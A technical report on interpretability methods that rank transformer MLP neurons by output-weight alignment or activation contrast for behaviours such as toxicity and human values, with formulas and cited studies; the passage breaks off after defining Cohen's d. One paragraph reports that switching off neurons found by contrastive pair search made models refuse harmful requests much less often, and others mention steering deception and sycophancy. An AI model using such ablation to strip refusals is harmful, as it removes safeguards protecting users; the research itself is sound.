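# Weight-based and activation-based scores for finding the neurons behind a behaviour

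## Neurons, output weights and behaviour directions

A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers who want to explain or weaken a behaviour of the model, such as toxic language or a tendency to defend tradition, often start by looking for the neurons behind it. There are too many neurons to study one by one, so researchers rank them, commonly with one of two kinds of score. A weight-based score compares the vector that a neuron adds to the model's internal state with a vector that represents the behaviour. An activation-based score measures how differently a neuron fires when the behaviour is present and when it is absent, as the model runs on text. The two scores can pick out different neurons. The weight-based score is more appealing because it doesn't require recording how neurons fire, but it is an open question how much it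 can show about what a neuron does while the model is running.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each attention layer, which moves information between token positions, is followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, computes something, and adds the result back to the stream. Researchers call the multiplication "reading" and the addition "writing". After the last layer, the model multiplies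 the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

Because everything is added, a researcher can split the final vector into the parts that came from each layer or each neuron. What a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer adds the opposite. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis, so rotating it and every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful, and it is more natural to look for directions.

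The model normalises the stream before each layer reads it, so the effect of a contribution depends on how large everything else in the stream is. Elhage and colleagues fold this step into the neighbouring matrices, which accounts for it except for a scaling factor that varies with the input. Most work on neuron scores does something similar or ignores the step.

### What one neuron adds

The hidden units of the MLP layers are the neurons. In an MLP of the older, plain kind, the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

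$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the (normalised) residual stream at one token. The neuron takes the dot product of $x$ with its input weights $k_i$, then applies a fixed nonlinear function $f$ to get a single number, the activation $m_i$. The vector $v_i$ holds the neuron's output weights. After training, $v_i$ is fixed while $m_i$ varies from token to token, so the neuron can only change the residual stream along the line through $v_i$. The activation determines how far and which way.

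The function $f$ matters because it can make a neuron's activation negative. GPT-2 uses GELU, which is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.17. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that 87% of GPT-2 Medium's neurons had a negative activation on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Most of its neurons were therefore adding a small negative multiple of their output weights.

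Current models mostly use a gated MLP instead, usually a variant called SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models built with it. The sum over neurons stays the same. What changes is the activation, which is now a product of two readings of the stream:

$$m_i=\phi(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x),\qquad \phi(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $g_i$ the gate weights and $u_i$ the linear input weights. For large positive $z$ the gate $\phi(z)$ is nearly $z$ itself, so it has no ceiling. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing these large values in small trained models made them worse, so the models were making use of them. The linear factor has no ceiling or floor either. Suppose the gate reading is 4 and the linear reading is −3: the gate comes to about 3.9 and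 the activation to about −11.8. With a gate reading of −1 and the same linear reading, the activation is about +0.8. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress, the same gated neuron can add its output weights strongly in one context and subtract them strongly in another. In the three gated models that Yang and colleagues examined, almost exactly half the neurons had negative activations.

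Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of a gated neuron's linear input weights and output weights together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The flip does, however, reverse the direction of the output weights and the sign of any score computed from them alone. Saying that a gated neuron "points towards toxicity" is therefore meaningless unless one knows the sign of the accompanying activation. The product $m_i v_i$ does not change under the flip.

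"Value vector" has two meanings in this literature. Many papers use it for $v_i$, after an older view of the MLP as a memory of keys and values. Others, which study human values such as benevolence, use it for the direction that represents the behaviour. To avoid confusion, this report calls the first "output weights" and the second the "behaviour direction".

### Output weights as concepts

The habit of reading meaning into output weights goes back to Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They took the dot product of a neuron's output weights with the embedding $e_w$ of each word $w$ in the vocabulary. The neuron's effect on the score of that word is then

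$$e_w\cdot(m_i v_i)=m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$$

They called $e_w\cdot v_i$ the static score, since it does not depend on the input, and $m_i$ the dynamic coefficient. This distinction already separates weight-based scores from activation-based ones.

To test whether the static scores were meaningful, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look at the 30 top-scoring tokens for each of a random sample of neurons and mark any pattern shared by at least four tokens. The annotators matched 55% of the tokens to a concept in WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia, and 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors with similar statistics, the figures were 23% and 16%, so the scores carried a real signal, but the annotators also found a fair number of patterns in noise. Geva and colleagues then cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by raising the activations of ten neurons. This result is impressive, but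 it shows the effect of forcing those neurons to fire, not how much they contribute without intervention.

These results are now dated and come from small models without gates. More recently, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) assume that most neurons mix several concepts, and they split each weight vector into simpler directions before interpreting it. Even a neuron whose output weights lean towards a behaviour will often have other concepts mixed into the same vector.

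### Making a behaviour direction

Looking at top tokens works acceptably for swearing, which has its own vocabulary, but less well for behaviours like conformity, which a model can express in ordinary words. For such behaviours, researchers build a direction from the residual stream, assuming that models encode many concepts approximately as directions in that space (the linear representation hypothesis).

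One way is to subtract averages. Let $R_+$ be a set of responses that show the behaviour, $R_-$ a set that do not, and $\bar a(r)$ the residual stream at some chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of response $r$. The behaviour direction is

$$b=\frac{1}{|R_+|}\sum_{r\in R_+}\bar a(r)\;-\;\frac{1}{|R_-|}\sum_{r\in R_-}\bar a(r)$$

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) made directions this way for the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. They collected 26,334 opening queries from real chatbot conversations. The model answered them once with no instructions and once with a system prompt telling it to hold a given value, and GPT-4o-mini sorted each set of answers by whether they expressed that value. This gave two directions per value at each layer.

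The other way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the averaged stream $\bar a$ and estimates the probability that the text shows the behaviour:

$$P(\text{behaviour}\mid\bar a)=\sigma(w\cdot\bar a+c)$$

The trained weights $w$ then serve as the direction, and $c$ is a constant offset. Yang and colleagues trained toxicity probes on the final layer of four models, using a public collection of 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Every probe classified more than 91% of the test comments correctly.

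The two recipes can give different directions, even on the same data. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best probe has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}b$, where $b$ is the difference of means. Compared with $b$, the probe puts less weight on directions in which the stream varies a lot within each class. A neuron can line up well with one direction and poorly with the other, so its weight score depends on the recipe and the layer.

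High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The usual check is steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction while the model runs and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the probe from the final layer, the average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.545 to 0.310 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.496 to 0.335 in Llama-3.1-8B, though Llama's output also became somewhat less fluent. The directions therefore do have an effect, but a single one may be too crude. In GPT-2 Medium, the same researchers extracted three separate axes from the output weights of 128 toxic-aligned neurons, corresponding roughly to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of all neurons pointed towards toxicity on at least one axis and away from it on another, so whether such a neuron counts as "toxic" depends on the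 axis used.

### Three meanings of "behaviour-relevant"

Once we have a direction for a behaviour, calling a neuron "relevant" to that behaviour can mean at least three different things, and each needs different evidence.

Saying that a neuron is behind a behaviour can mean that it writes along the behaviour's direction, i.e. that its output weights have a sizeable component there. A weight score measures this component as a cosine or a dot product. Han and colleagues select their "value neurons" by projecting each neuron's output weights onto the plane spanned by their two directions for a value and keeping the neurons with the longest projections. The ranking doesn't use activations. The projection gives the neuron's contribution per unit of activation, so a neuron that never fires can score as high as one that fires at every token.

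Saying that a neuron is behind a behaviour can also mean that its activation tracks the behaviour, being higher or lower on text that shows it. The activation contrast measures this as the difference between the neuron's mean activations on text that shows the behaviour and text that doesn't. But a neuron may fire on toxic text because it responds to exclamation marks, and its output may have nothing to do with toxicity. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that the signs of gated neurons' activations carry readable information about concepts, but adds that these measurements are correlational and do not establish that the neurons write the concepts into the residual stream.

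Some researchers combine activation-based and weight-based evidence. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output weight vector, on the grounds that the activation measures only how strongly the neuron responds and the length measures only how much a response could matter. The product is a sensible measure of the size of a neuron's output, but it ignores the output's direction, so a neuron with a high score may write in a direction unrelated to the behaviour.

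The strongest claim is that changing the neuron changes the behaviour. Only an intervention can support this claim, either ablation (setting the activation to zero or to its average) or patching (replacing it with its value from another run or another model). Good evidence that a neuron tracks a concept does not guarantee that intervening on it will have the expected effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, using only the 0.6% or so that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained. The descriptions predicted moderately well when the neurons fire (precision 0.64, recall 0.50), but interventions on the neurons gave no evidence that any of them played a causal role for the concept described.

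A neuron can also contribute to a behaviour even when removing it has little effect, because other neurons can compensate. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six shifted the model's next-token probabilities a great deal, by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Removing any one of the six also had almost no effect, so testing them one at a time would have missed them all.

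### What each score costs

Only an intervention can establish that a neuron causes a behaviour, but interventions are slow and there are many neurons. In practice, researchers choose which neurons to test using either the weight-based or the activation-based score, both of which are faster to compute. This is the main reason to compare the two scores.

The weight score takes little compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, each with 4,096 output weights, so scoring all of them against one direction takes about 1.9 billion multiplications, roughly a quarter of what the model uses to process a single token. Once the direction exists, the score needs no forward passes (runs of the model on text). The activation contrast requires running the model on a whole dataset of contrasting texts, and any quirk of the dataset affects the score. Avrahamy and colleagues prefer to work on weights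 for similar reasons: the choice of inputs can introduce bias, and running the model on them can take a lot of compute.

Comparing weights with a direction requires building the direction first, however. Han and colleagues needed tens of thousands of queries, with a labelled response to each, to build theirs. Recording the neurons' activations during those same runs would have given them an activation contrast with little extra work. The weight-based score does save work when someone else has already built the direction, or when it can be built without such data. Yang and colleagues tried building a toxicity direction without the data by averaging the embeddings of five offensive tokens and subtracting the average for five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "thanks". They used the result in place of their probe to choose which activations to edit. Toxicity still fell in all four models, though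 by somewhat less than with the probe at the same settings.

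## Scoring neurons from their output weights

To rank neurons by weight score, a researcher compares each neuron's output weights $v_i$ with a behaviour direction $b$, sorts the neurons by the result and applies a cut-off. The neurons selected depend on the measure, the cut-off and the direction, including the layer it comes from.

### Cosine or dot product

The two usual measures are the cosine and the dot product with the unit direction $\hat b=b/\lVert b\rVert$:

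$$\cos(v_i,b)=\frac{v_i\cdot \hat b}{\lVert v_i\rVert},\qquad d_i=v_i\cdot\hat b=\lVert v_i\rVert\cos(v_i,b)$$

The dot product is the distance the residual stream moves along the behaviour direction per unit of activation. The cosine divides out the length (the norm) of the output weights, so it measures how much of the neuron's output goes in that direction. For example, a neuron with output weights of length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.30 has a dot product of 0.15, while one with length 2 and a cosine of 0.10 has a dot product of 0.20. The cosine ranks the first neuron higher, and the dot product ranks the second higher. At equal activations, the second neuron moves the stream further towards the behaviour, but it also adds about four times as much in other directions. The cosine is therefore better suited to finding specialised neurons, and the dot product to finding large contributors.

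In gated models, unlike the cosine, the dot product depends on how a neuron's scale is divided between its input and output weights. A gated neuron's activation is proportional to its linear input weights $u_i$, so doubling $u_i$ and halving the output weights $v_i$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but halves its dot product with $b$. The length of $v_i$ therefore means little unless we know how large the neuron's activations usually are. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, probably limits this problem, because among equivalent rescalings of a neuron the penalty is smallest when $u_i$ and $v_i$ have equal lengths. But it doesn't make the lengths of output weights comparable between neurons that fire at very different strengths.

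For gated neurons, both measures change sign under the flip that Gerstner and Schütze pointed out, so it makes sense to rank neurons by absolute value. A neuron scoring −0.3 is as good a candidate as one scoring +0.3. In GPT-2, however, the sign matters because a GELU neuron cannot have a large negative activation.

### How large a cosine arises by chance

Two unrelated vectors are almost never exactly perpendicular, so some neurons' output weights will point partly along any direction we choose, even a meaningless one. If we draw a unit vector at random in $n$ dimensions, its cosine with a fixed direction has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. This is because we can rotate the axes so that the fixed direction becomes the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the vector's first coordinate. The squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages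 $1/n$.

For Qwen2.5-7B, with $n=3{,}584$, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.017. The model has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, or 530,432 in all. The largest of that many random draws typically lies about 4.8 standard deviations from zero, so the top-ranked neuron would have a cosine of about 0.08 even if every output vector were random.

| Model | Dimensions | Neurons | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Largest random cosine (typical) |
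|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 98,304 | 0.031 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 530,432 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 458,752 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

A neuron needs a higher cosine to stand out in a small model. A cosine of 0.10 would stand out in Qwen2.5-7B, but about 70 random neurons would reach it in GPT-2 Medium, where researchers have often picked toxic neurons by cosine. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, nearly 1,500 random neurons would have a cosine beyond ±0.05, a threshold that can look strict.

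*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines of 0 ± 0.02 between random directions in Gemma-3 12B, close to what the formula gives. But real output weights and behaviour directions are not random, and both may favour the few dimensions in which the residual stream varies most. If so, they will align more often than random vectors do, whatever the behaviour. Shuffling the labels on the responses, rebuilding the direction from the shuffled sets and scoring all the neurons again gives a stricter baseline. This needs no new runs of the model if the averaged residual streams have been saved.

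Even a neuron with a cosine far above the chance baseline writes mostly in other directions. The squared cosine is the share of the output weights' squared length that lies along the direction, which is 0.6% for a cosine of 0.08 and 9% for a cosine of 0.30.

### Value neurons

Han and colleagues used a weight score to find neurons for Schwartz's ten values in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each value, they used an intrinsic direction, $b_{\text{int}}$, obtained without a system prompt, and a prompted direction, $b_{\text{pr}}$, obtained with one. The two directions had a positive cosine in every layer but were not identical. They wanted to know which neurons serve both intrinsic and prompted expression of a value and which serve only one.

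They first put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which gives two perpendicular unit axes in the plane that the directions span. The shared axis $a_1$ is the unit vector that maximises

$$(a\cdot b_{\text{int}})^2+(a\cdot b_{\text{pr}})^2$$

and the difference axis $a_2$ is perpendicular to it. If the two directions have equal length, the shared axis runs exactly halfway between them. If one is longer, the shared axis tilts towards it.

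Each neuron then gets two coordinates, $p_{i1}=v_i\cdot a_1$ and $p_{i2}=v_i\cdot a_2$, and from these a length and an angle:

$$I_i=\sqrt{p_{i1}^2+p_{i2}^2},\qquad \theta_i=\operatorname{atan2}(p_{i2},p_{i1})$$

The weight score is the length $I_i$. It is computed from dot products, so neurons with long output weights tend to score higher. Han and colleagues kept the top 15% of neurons by $I_i$ and sorted them by angle. They classed neurons within 30° of the shared axis as shared, and neurons within 60° of the difference axis, on either side, as unique to one kind of expression.

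A top-15% cut-off always returns neurons, even if the weights are random. If all output vectors had the same length and random directions, a neuron would make the cut with a projection onto the plane only about 3% as long as its output vector. The angles are more informative. Random output weights would be spread evenly around the circle, with a sixth in the shared group and a third in each of the two unique groups. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, Han and colleagues found that shared neurons outnumbered both kinds of unique neuron, and this held when they varied the filter from 1% to 30% and the angle from 15° to 45°. Chance alone would not produce that pattern, but a general tendency of output weights to lie along the shared axis might.

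The number of shared neurons was large, ranging from 5,663 with the strictest filter to 36,929 with the loosest. One per cent of all the neurons in the model is only about 5,300, so these counts presumably combine several values. Taken literally, the angle rule leaves out neurons that point almost directly backwards along the shared axis, at angles near 180°, even though in these gated models such a neuron may do exactly the same thing as one that points forwards.

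To test whether the selected neurons mattered, Han and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor $\beta>1$ while the model answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire, Schwartz's own survey, in which the respondent rates on a six-point scale how much each described person resembles them. For a selected set $S$, this intervention changes what the neurons write along the behaviour direction by

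$$(\beta-1)\sum_{i\in S} m_i\,(v_i\cdot\hat b)$$

The researchers increased $\beta$ as far as they could without lowering the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than about five points. The table gives the average change in the questionnaire score over the ten values and five languages.

| Model | $\beta$ | Shared neurons | Unique to intrinsic | Unique to prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
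| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | +1.44 | +0.39 | +0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | +0.72 | +0.47 | +0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.37 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying the shared neurons produced most of the gain that steering did. Adding the full intrinsic direction to the residual stream raised the same score by 1.74, and adding the prompted direction raised it by 2.21. The effect of the shared neurons was also positive in Llama, but smaller. In the smallest model, amplifying any of the three groups raised the score slightly in English, by 0.34 to 0.39 points, but lowered it on average across languages. The shared neurons did no better than the other two groups in that model, even in English.

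These results are good evidence that the selected sets contain neurons able to move the model towards a value, but weaker evidence for the score of any particular neuron. The sum above depends on the activations as well as the weights, so a few active neurons could account for the whole result. The shared group was also the largest, so if the researchers amplified every neuron in each group, part of its lead over the other groups may come from its size. Finally, multiplying thousands of activations by seven produces a state that the model would never reach by itself.

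Han and colleagues also used a language model to describe what the neurons respond to. The most active shared neurons for Security responded to institutional risk and safety, and those for Universalism to social ideals and collective welfare. Among the unique neurons, some intrinsic ones for Achievement responded to mentions of personal projects and overcoming setbacks, while prompted ones for Security responded to words like "warning" and "threat". These descriptions are encouraging, but they don't cover the neurons that stay inactive, because the researchers first selected a set of neurons by their weights and then used activation to choose which of those to describe.

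### Reading output weights through the vocabulary

The static scores that Geva and colleagues used are also weight scores, but they don't require building a direction from responses. A neuron's static scores for all tokens are $z=v_iU$, where $U$ is the unembedding matrix. Each entry $z_w$ is the dot product of $v_i$ with $U_w$, the column for token $w$, which serves as the direction. Averaging $z_w$ over a list of words that express the behaviour gives the same result as scoring the neuron once against the average of their unembedding vectors. The vocabulary method is therefore the ordinary procedure with a direction made from a word list, and how well it works depends on how well the list represents the behaviour.

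A word list may represent one kind of value expression much better than another. Han and colleagues passed their directions through the unembedding matrix and found that prompted directions concentrated on obvious terms, such as "success" for Achievement, while intrinsic directions spread over a much broader vocabulary. A search for neurons that promote "success" would probably favour prompted expression. Even a direction's own top tokens were a poor guide to the words in the steered responses. The top 50 tokens of a direction and the 50 most frequent tokens in those responses had about one token in common for intrinsic directions and five or six for prompted ones.

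The vocabulary can, however, reveal something that a single cosine hides, which is whether a neuron's output weights carry one concept or several. Avrahamy and colleagues measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised token scores:

$$\operatorname{Kurt}(z)=\frac1V\sum_{w}\left(\frac{z_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 50 tokens out of 100,000 lie 20 standard deviations from the mean, those 50 alone contribute 80. High kurtosis therefore indicates that a vector acts strongly on a few tokens and barely touches the rest. The researchers checked the measure on neurons that earlier work had identified as carrying a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in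 Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

Most neurons don't look like that. ROTATE, the method with which Avrahamy and colleagues split them into simpler directions, turns a weight vector $w$ into a nearby vector $w'$ of the same length by minimising

$$-\lambda\log\bigl(1+\operatorname{Kurt}(w'U)\bigr)+1-\cos(w,w')$$

The kurtosis term favours vectors that act on few tokens, the cosine term keeps $w'$ close to the original weights, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The researchers call each such vector a vocabulary channel. After finding one, the method masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search to find a different one. After fifty rounds, the researchers could rebuild the original weights from the channels with a cosine above 0.95.

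A decomposition of this kind could be an artefact of the method, since an optimiser set to find fifty peaks may well return fifty. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore tested whether the channels from the gate weights, which affect when a neuron fires, matched the neurons' behaviour. A language model wrote some examples that fit a channel's description and some that didn't, and the channel passed if the fitting examples activated the neuron significantly more. For 100 random neurons per layer, the average pass rate was 0.71 in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.58 in layer 22. In two layers of Gemma-2-2B it was 0.46 and 0.47. Chance levels were between 0.17 and 0.25, so although many channels failed, far more passed than an arbitrary decomposition would produce. A simpler method, which repeatedly took a neuron's top tokens and masked them, did no better than chance on Gemma, so lists of top tokens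 are evidently not enough to separate the concepts.

The researchers also ran ROTATE on output weights, and report that removing single channels selectively stopped neurons from promoting the corresponding concepts. This matters for the weight score, which combines all the channels into a single number. Suppose a neuron's output weights consist of $k$ perpendicular parts of equal length, one of which lies exactly along the behaviour direction. The cosine is then $1/\sqrt k$, which is 0.58 for three parts, 0.32 for ten and 0.14 for fifty. With the length of each part fixed, the dot product is the same in each case. If two parts point in opposite ways along the direction, they cancel, and both the cosine and the dot product can be near zero for a neuron with a clear toxic channel. Real channels overlap and differ in size, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a low cosine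 can mean either that a neuron is unrelated to the behaviour or that it also carries many other things.

### How the ranking depends on the direction

Everything so far takes the direction as given, but any mistake in it passes straight into the ranking. Suppose two researchers build unit directions $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the same behaviour, with cosine $c$ between them. We can write

$$b_2=c\,b_1+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;r$$

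where $r$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $b_1$. A neuron whose output weights have cosine $s$ with $b_1$ and $t$ with $r$ then has a cosine of $cs+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,t$ with $b_2$. At $c=0.80$ the second coefficient is 0.6, which is larger than one might expect from two directions that seem to agree well. A neuron with $s=0.20$ and $t=0$ scores 0.16 on the new direction, while one with $s=0.05$ and $t=0.25$ scores 0.19 and overtakes it. At $c=0.97$ the same two neurons score 0.19 and 0.11, and keep their order.

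How closely two methods agree depends on the behaviour and the data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression on pairs of honest and dishonest responses, and on pairs of compassionate and dismissive ones. They report that the directions it found closely matched the difference of means at all layers for both traits. One possible reason is that each training set had only 50 scenarios. With so few examples in thousands of dimensions, the result depends heavily on how strongly the regression penalises large weights. When the penalty is very strong and the classes are of equal size, logistic regression gives a direction proportional to the difference of means.

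In other cases the two recipes give different results. Han and colleagues trained logistic probes that classified responses with an F1 score of about 0.95. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with these probes raised questionnaire scores by 1.72 points for intrinsic values and 1.87 for prompted ones, compared with 2.41 and 2.84 for the difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the recipes on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better at detecting the behaviour and the difference of means was better at steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), which they attribute partly to the data. Neither recipe is therefore better in general, but a direction that steers well seems a safer basis for a weight score than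 one that only classifies well, because the score is supposed to find neurons that produce the behaviour.

Bajwa and Poesio, like many others, rescale every coordinate of the residual stream to unit variance before fitting a logistic regression probe. The probe's weights then apply to the rescaled coordinates, while a neuron's output weights apply to the original ones, so one has to divide each probe weight $w_j$ by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its coordinate before comparing them. This is because adding $m_iv_i$ to the stream changes the probe's output by $m_i\sum_j w_jv_{ij}/\sigma_j$. Skipping the division gives a list of the wrong neurons that still looks plausible.

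The prompts and dataset also make a difference. Nguyen and colleagues studied whether models admit to using hints. They added a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, to multiple-choice questions, and built directions from reasoning that did or didn't mention the cue. In Gemma-3 12B, the directions for three of the four cues had cosines between 0.49 and 0.82 with one another. These are far above chance, but two directions with a cosine of 0.49 share only about a quarter of their squared length. The method could matter too, since directions built for the same cue from the model's own reasoning and from templated completions had a cosine of 0.80.

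Oddly, these differences hardly affected steering. On MMLU questions, directions built in four different ways raised the rate at which Gemma-3 12B mentioned the cue by between 24 and 28 percentage points, and directions for one cue worked about as well on another. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared seven types of training prompt and similarly found that the directions for a given behaviour differed but steered about equally well overall.

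Two directions can both pass a steering test and still produce different top neurons. Either will do for steering a model, but passing the test doesn't settle which one to use for ranking neurons. A sensible precaution is to build several directions from different prompts and trust only the neurons that rank highly on all of them.

Even that won't help if every version of the direction contains the same unwanted component. When Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences pointed roughly the same way, with an average cosine of 0.48. They suggest that this common part reflects compliance with the system prompt. Steering along it supports this, since it raised accuracy in following instructions about grammatical gender in translation from 0.40 to 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.46 to 0.52 in Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are small,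 and Llama became much worse at following simple formatting and length constraints, so the common part is not a general ability to follow instructions. Still, a neuron that scores highly on the prompted direction for Tradition may have more to do with the presence of a prompt than with tradition.

Choosing the data carefully can remove some of these ingredients. In the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used, 29% of the negative examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right. Without them, a direction could represent agreement in general, and the top-ranked neurons would be agreement neurons. The choice of tokens also matters. When Han and colleagues averaged the residual stream over only the last five tokens of each response rather than all of them, the intrinsic directions for Llama-3.1-8B lowered the target values by 1.34 points on average instead of raising them. Those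 directions came from the same responses as the directions that worked, but ranking neurons against them would make little sense.

Researchers can also check what a direction represents without looking at neurons. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, placing compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Han and colleagues compared the layout of their ten shared axes with this circle, grouping the values into the theory's four broad domains. The fit in Qwen2.5-7B was $R^2=0.71$, against 0.56 for random directions. In the other two models, the shared axes also fitted better than random ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The shared axes in Qwen2.5-7B therefore seem to capture something about values, and their neurons also had the largest effect in the amplification test.

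### Directions and weights from different layers

A weight score often compares a direction from one layer with neurons in other layers. Han and colleagues took the directions from one layer $k$ and scored the neurons in all layers up to $k$. For Conformity in Qwen2.5-7B, they compared a direction from layer 14 with output weights from as far back as layer 0.

This is partly justified, because additions persist in the residual stream, so $m_i(v_i\cdot\hat b)$ is the direct contribution of a neuron in layer 3 to the behaviour direction at layer 14. But the layers in between also compute new outputs from what the neuron wrote. An early neuron may affect the behaviour mostly through these later outputs, which the score leaves out. The further the neuron is from the direction's layer, the more computation the score ignores. Neurons after layer $k$ cannot affect the stream at layer $k$, so scoring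 them against the layer-$k$ direction assumes that the direction still represents the same behaviour in later layers.

Building a separate direction for every layer avoids comparing distant layers, but the early directions may be poor. In Han and colleagues' two larger models, value directions steered best in the middle layers, which suggests that the first few layers don't yet represent values in a form later layers can easily use. Reading weights through the vocabulary instead compares every layer with the very end of the model, where the unembedding matrix is applied. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers 18 and 22 of Llama's 32 for their main tests because the stream is closer to the unembedding there. They included an early layer only in Gemma, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

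There is also no agreed way to choose the layer. Nguyen and colleagues took the layer where a probe best detected whether the model mentioned the cue, and acknowledge that this is a weak criterion. For one dataset it selected an early layer, and the resulting direction didn't align with those for the other datasets, although that direction still steered the model on them. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. Han and colleagues chose layers by steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the chosen layers were between 12 and 15, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the same procedure chose layer 0 for intrinsic Conformity and layer 27, the last, for prompted Self-Direction. A search for neurons that stopped at the chosen layer would cover one layer for that Conformity direction and the whole model for the Self-Direction one.

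## Scoring neurons from their activations

Unlike the weight score, the activation contrast doesn't require a behaviour direction. Its result depends on which texts and tokens the researcher chooses, and on how they turn the two sets of activations into one number per neuron.

### Recording the contrast

Researchers usually write the texts in pairs that share a question and differ in the behaviour. They record each activation $m_i$ just before the layer's output projection, the matrix that holds all the output weights, because the projection adds the neurons' outputs together. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, recorded MLP layers after the projection, so the study's "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of what each layer of GPT-2 Small adds to the residual stream.

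Let $\bar m_i(r)$ be the neuron's average activation over the chosen tokens of text $r$. With $R_+$ and $R_-$ as before, the raw activation contrast is

$$\Delta_i=\mu_i^+-\mu_i^-,\qquad \mu_i^{\pm}=\frac{1}{|R_\pm|}\sum_{r\in R_\pm}\bar m_i(r)$$

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) uses this difference almost unchanged in a method called contrastive neuron attribution. The method records activations only at the last token of each prompt and keeps the 0.1% of neurons with the largest $|\Delta_i|$ across all layers, which would be about 459 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off these neurons made instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests much less often.

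The raw contrast also depends on a gated neuron's scale, since the rescaling that halves its dot product doubles $\Delta_i$. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by multiplying the activation difference by the length of the output weights, $\lVert v_i\rVert$, then dividing by a scale for the layer. The product $|\Delta_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$ is the size of the change in the neuron's average output, and it is the same however the neuron's scale is split between its weights.

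### Raw and standardised differences

Some neurons have a large raw contrast only because their activations vary a lot on all text. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for this and gives Cohen's $d$, a common measure of effect size in psychology:

$$d_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{s_i},\qquad s_i=\sqrt{\frac{(s_i^+)^2+(s_i^-)^2}{2}}$$

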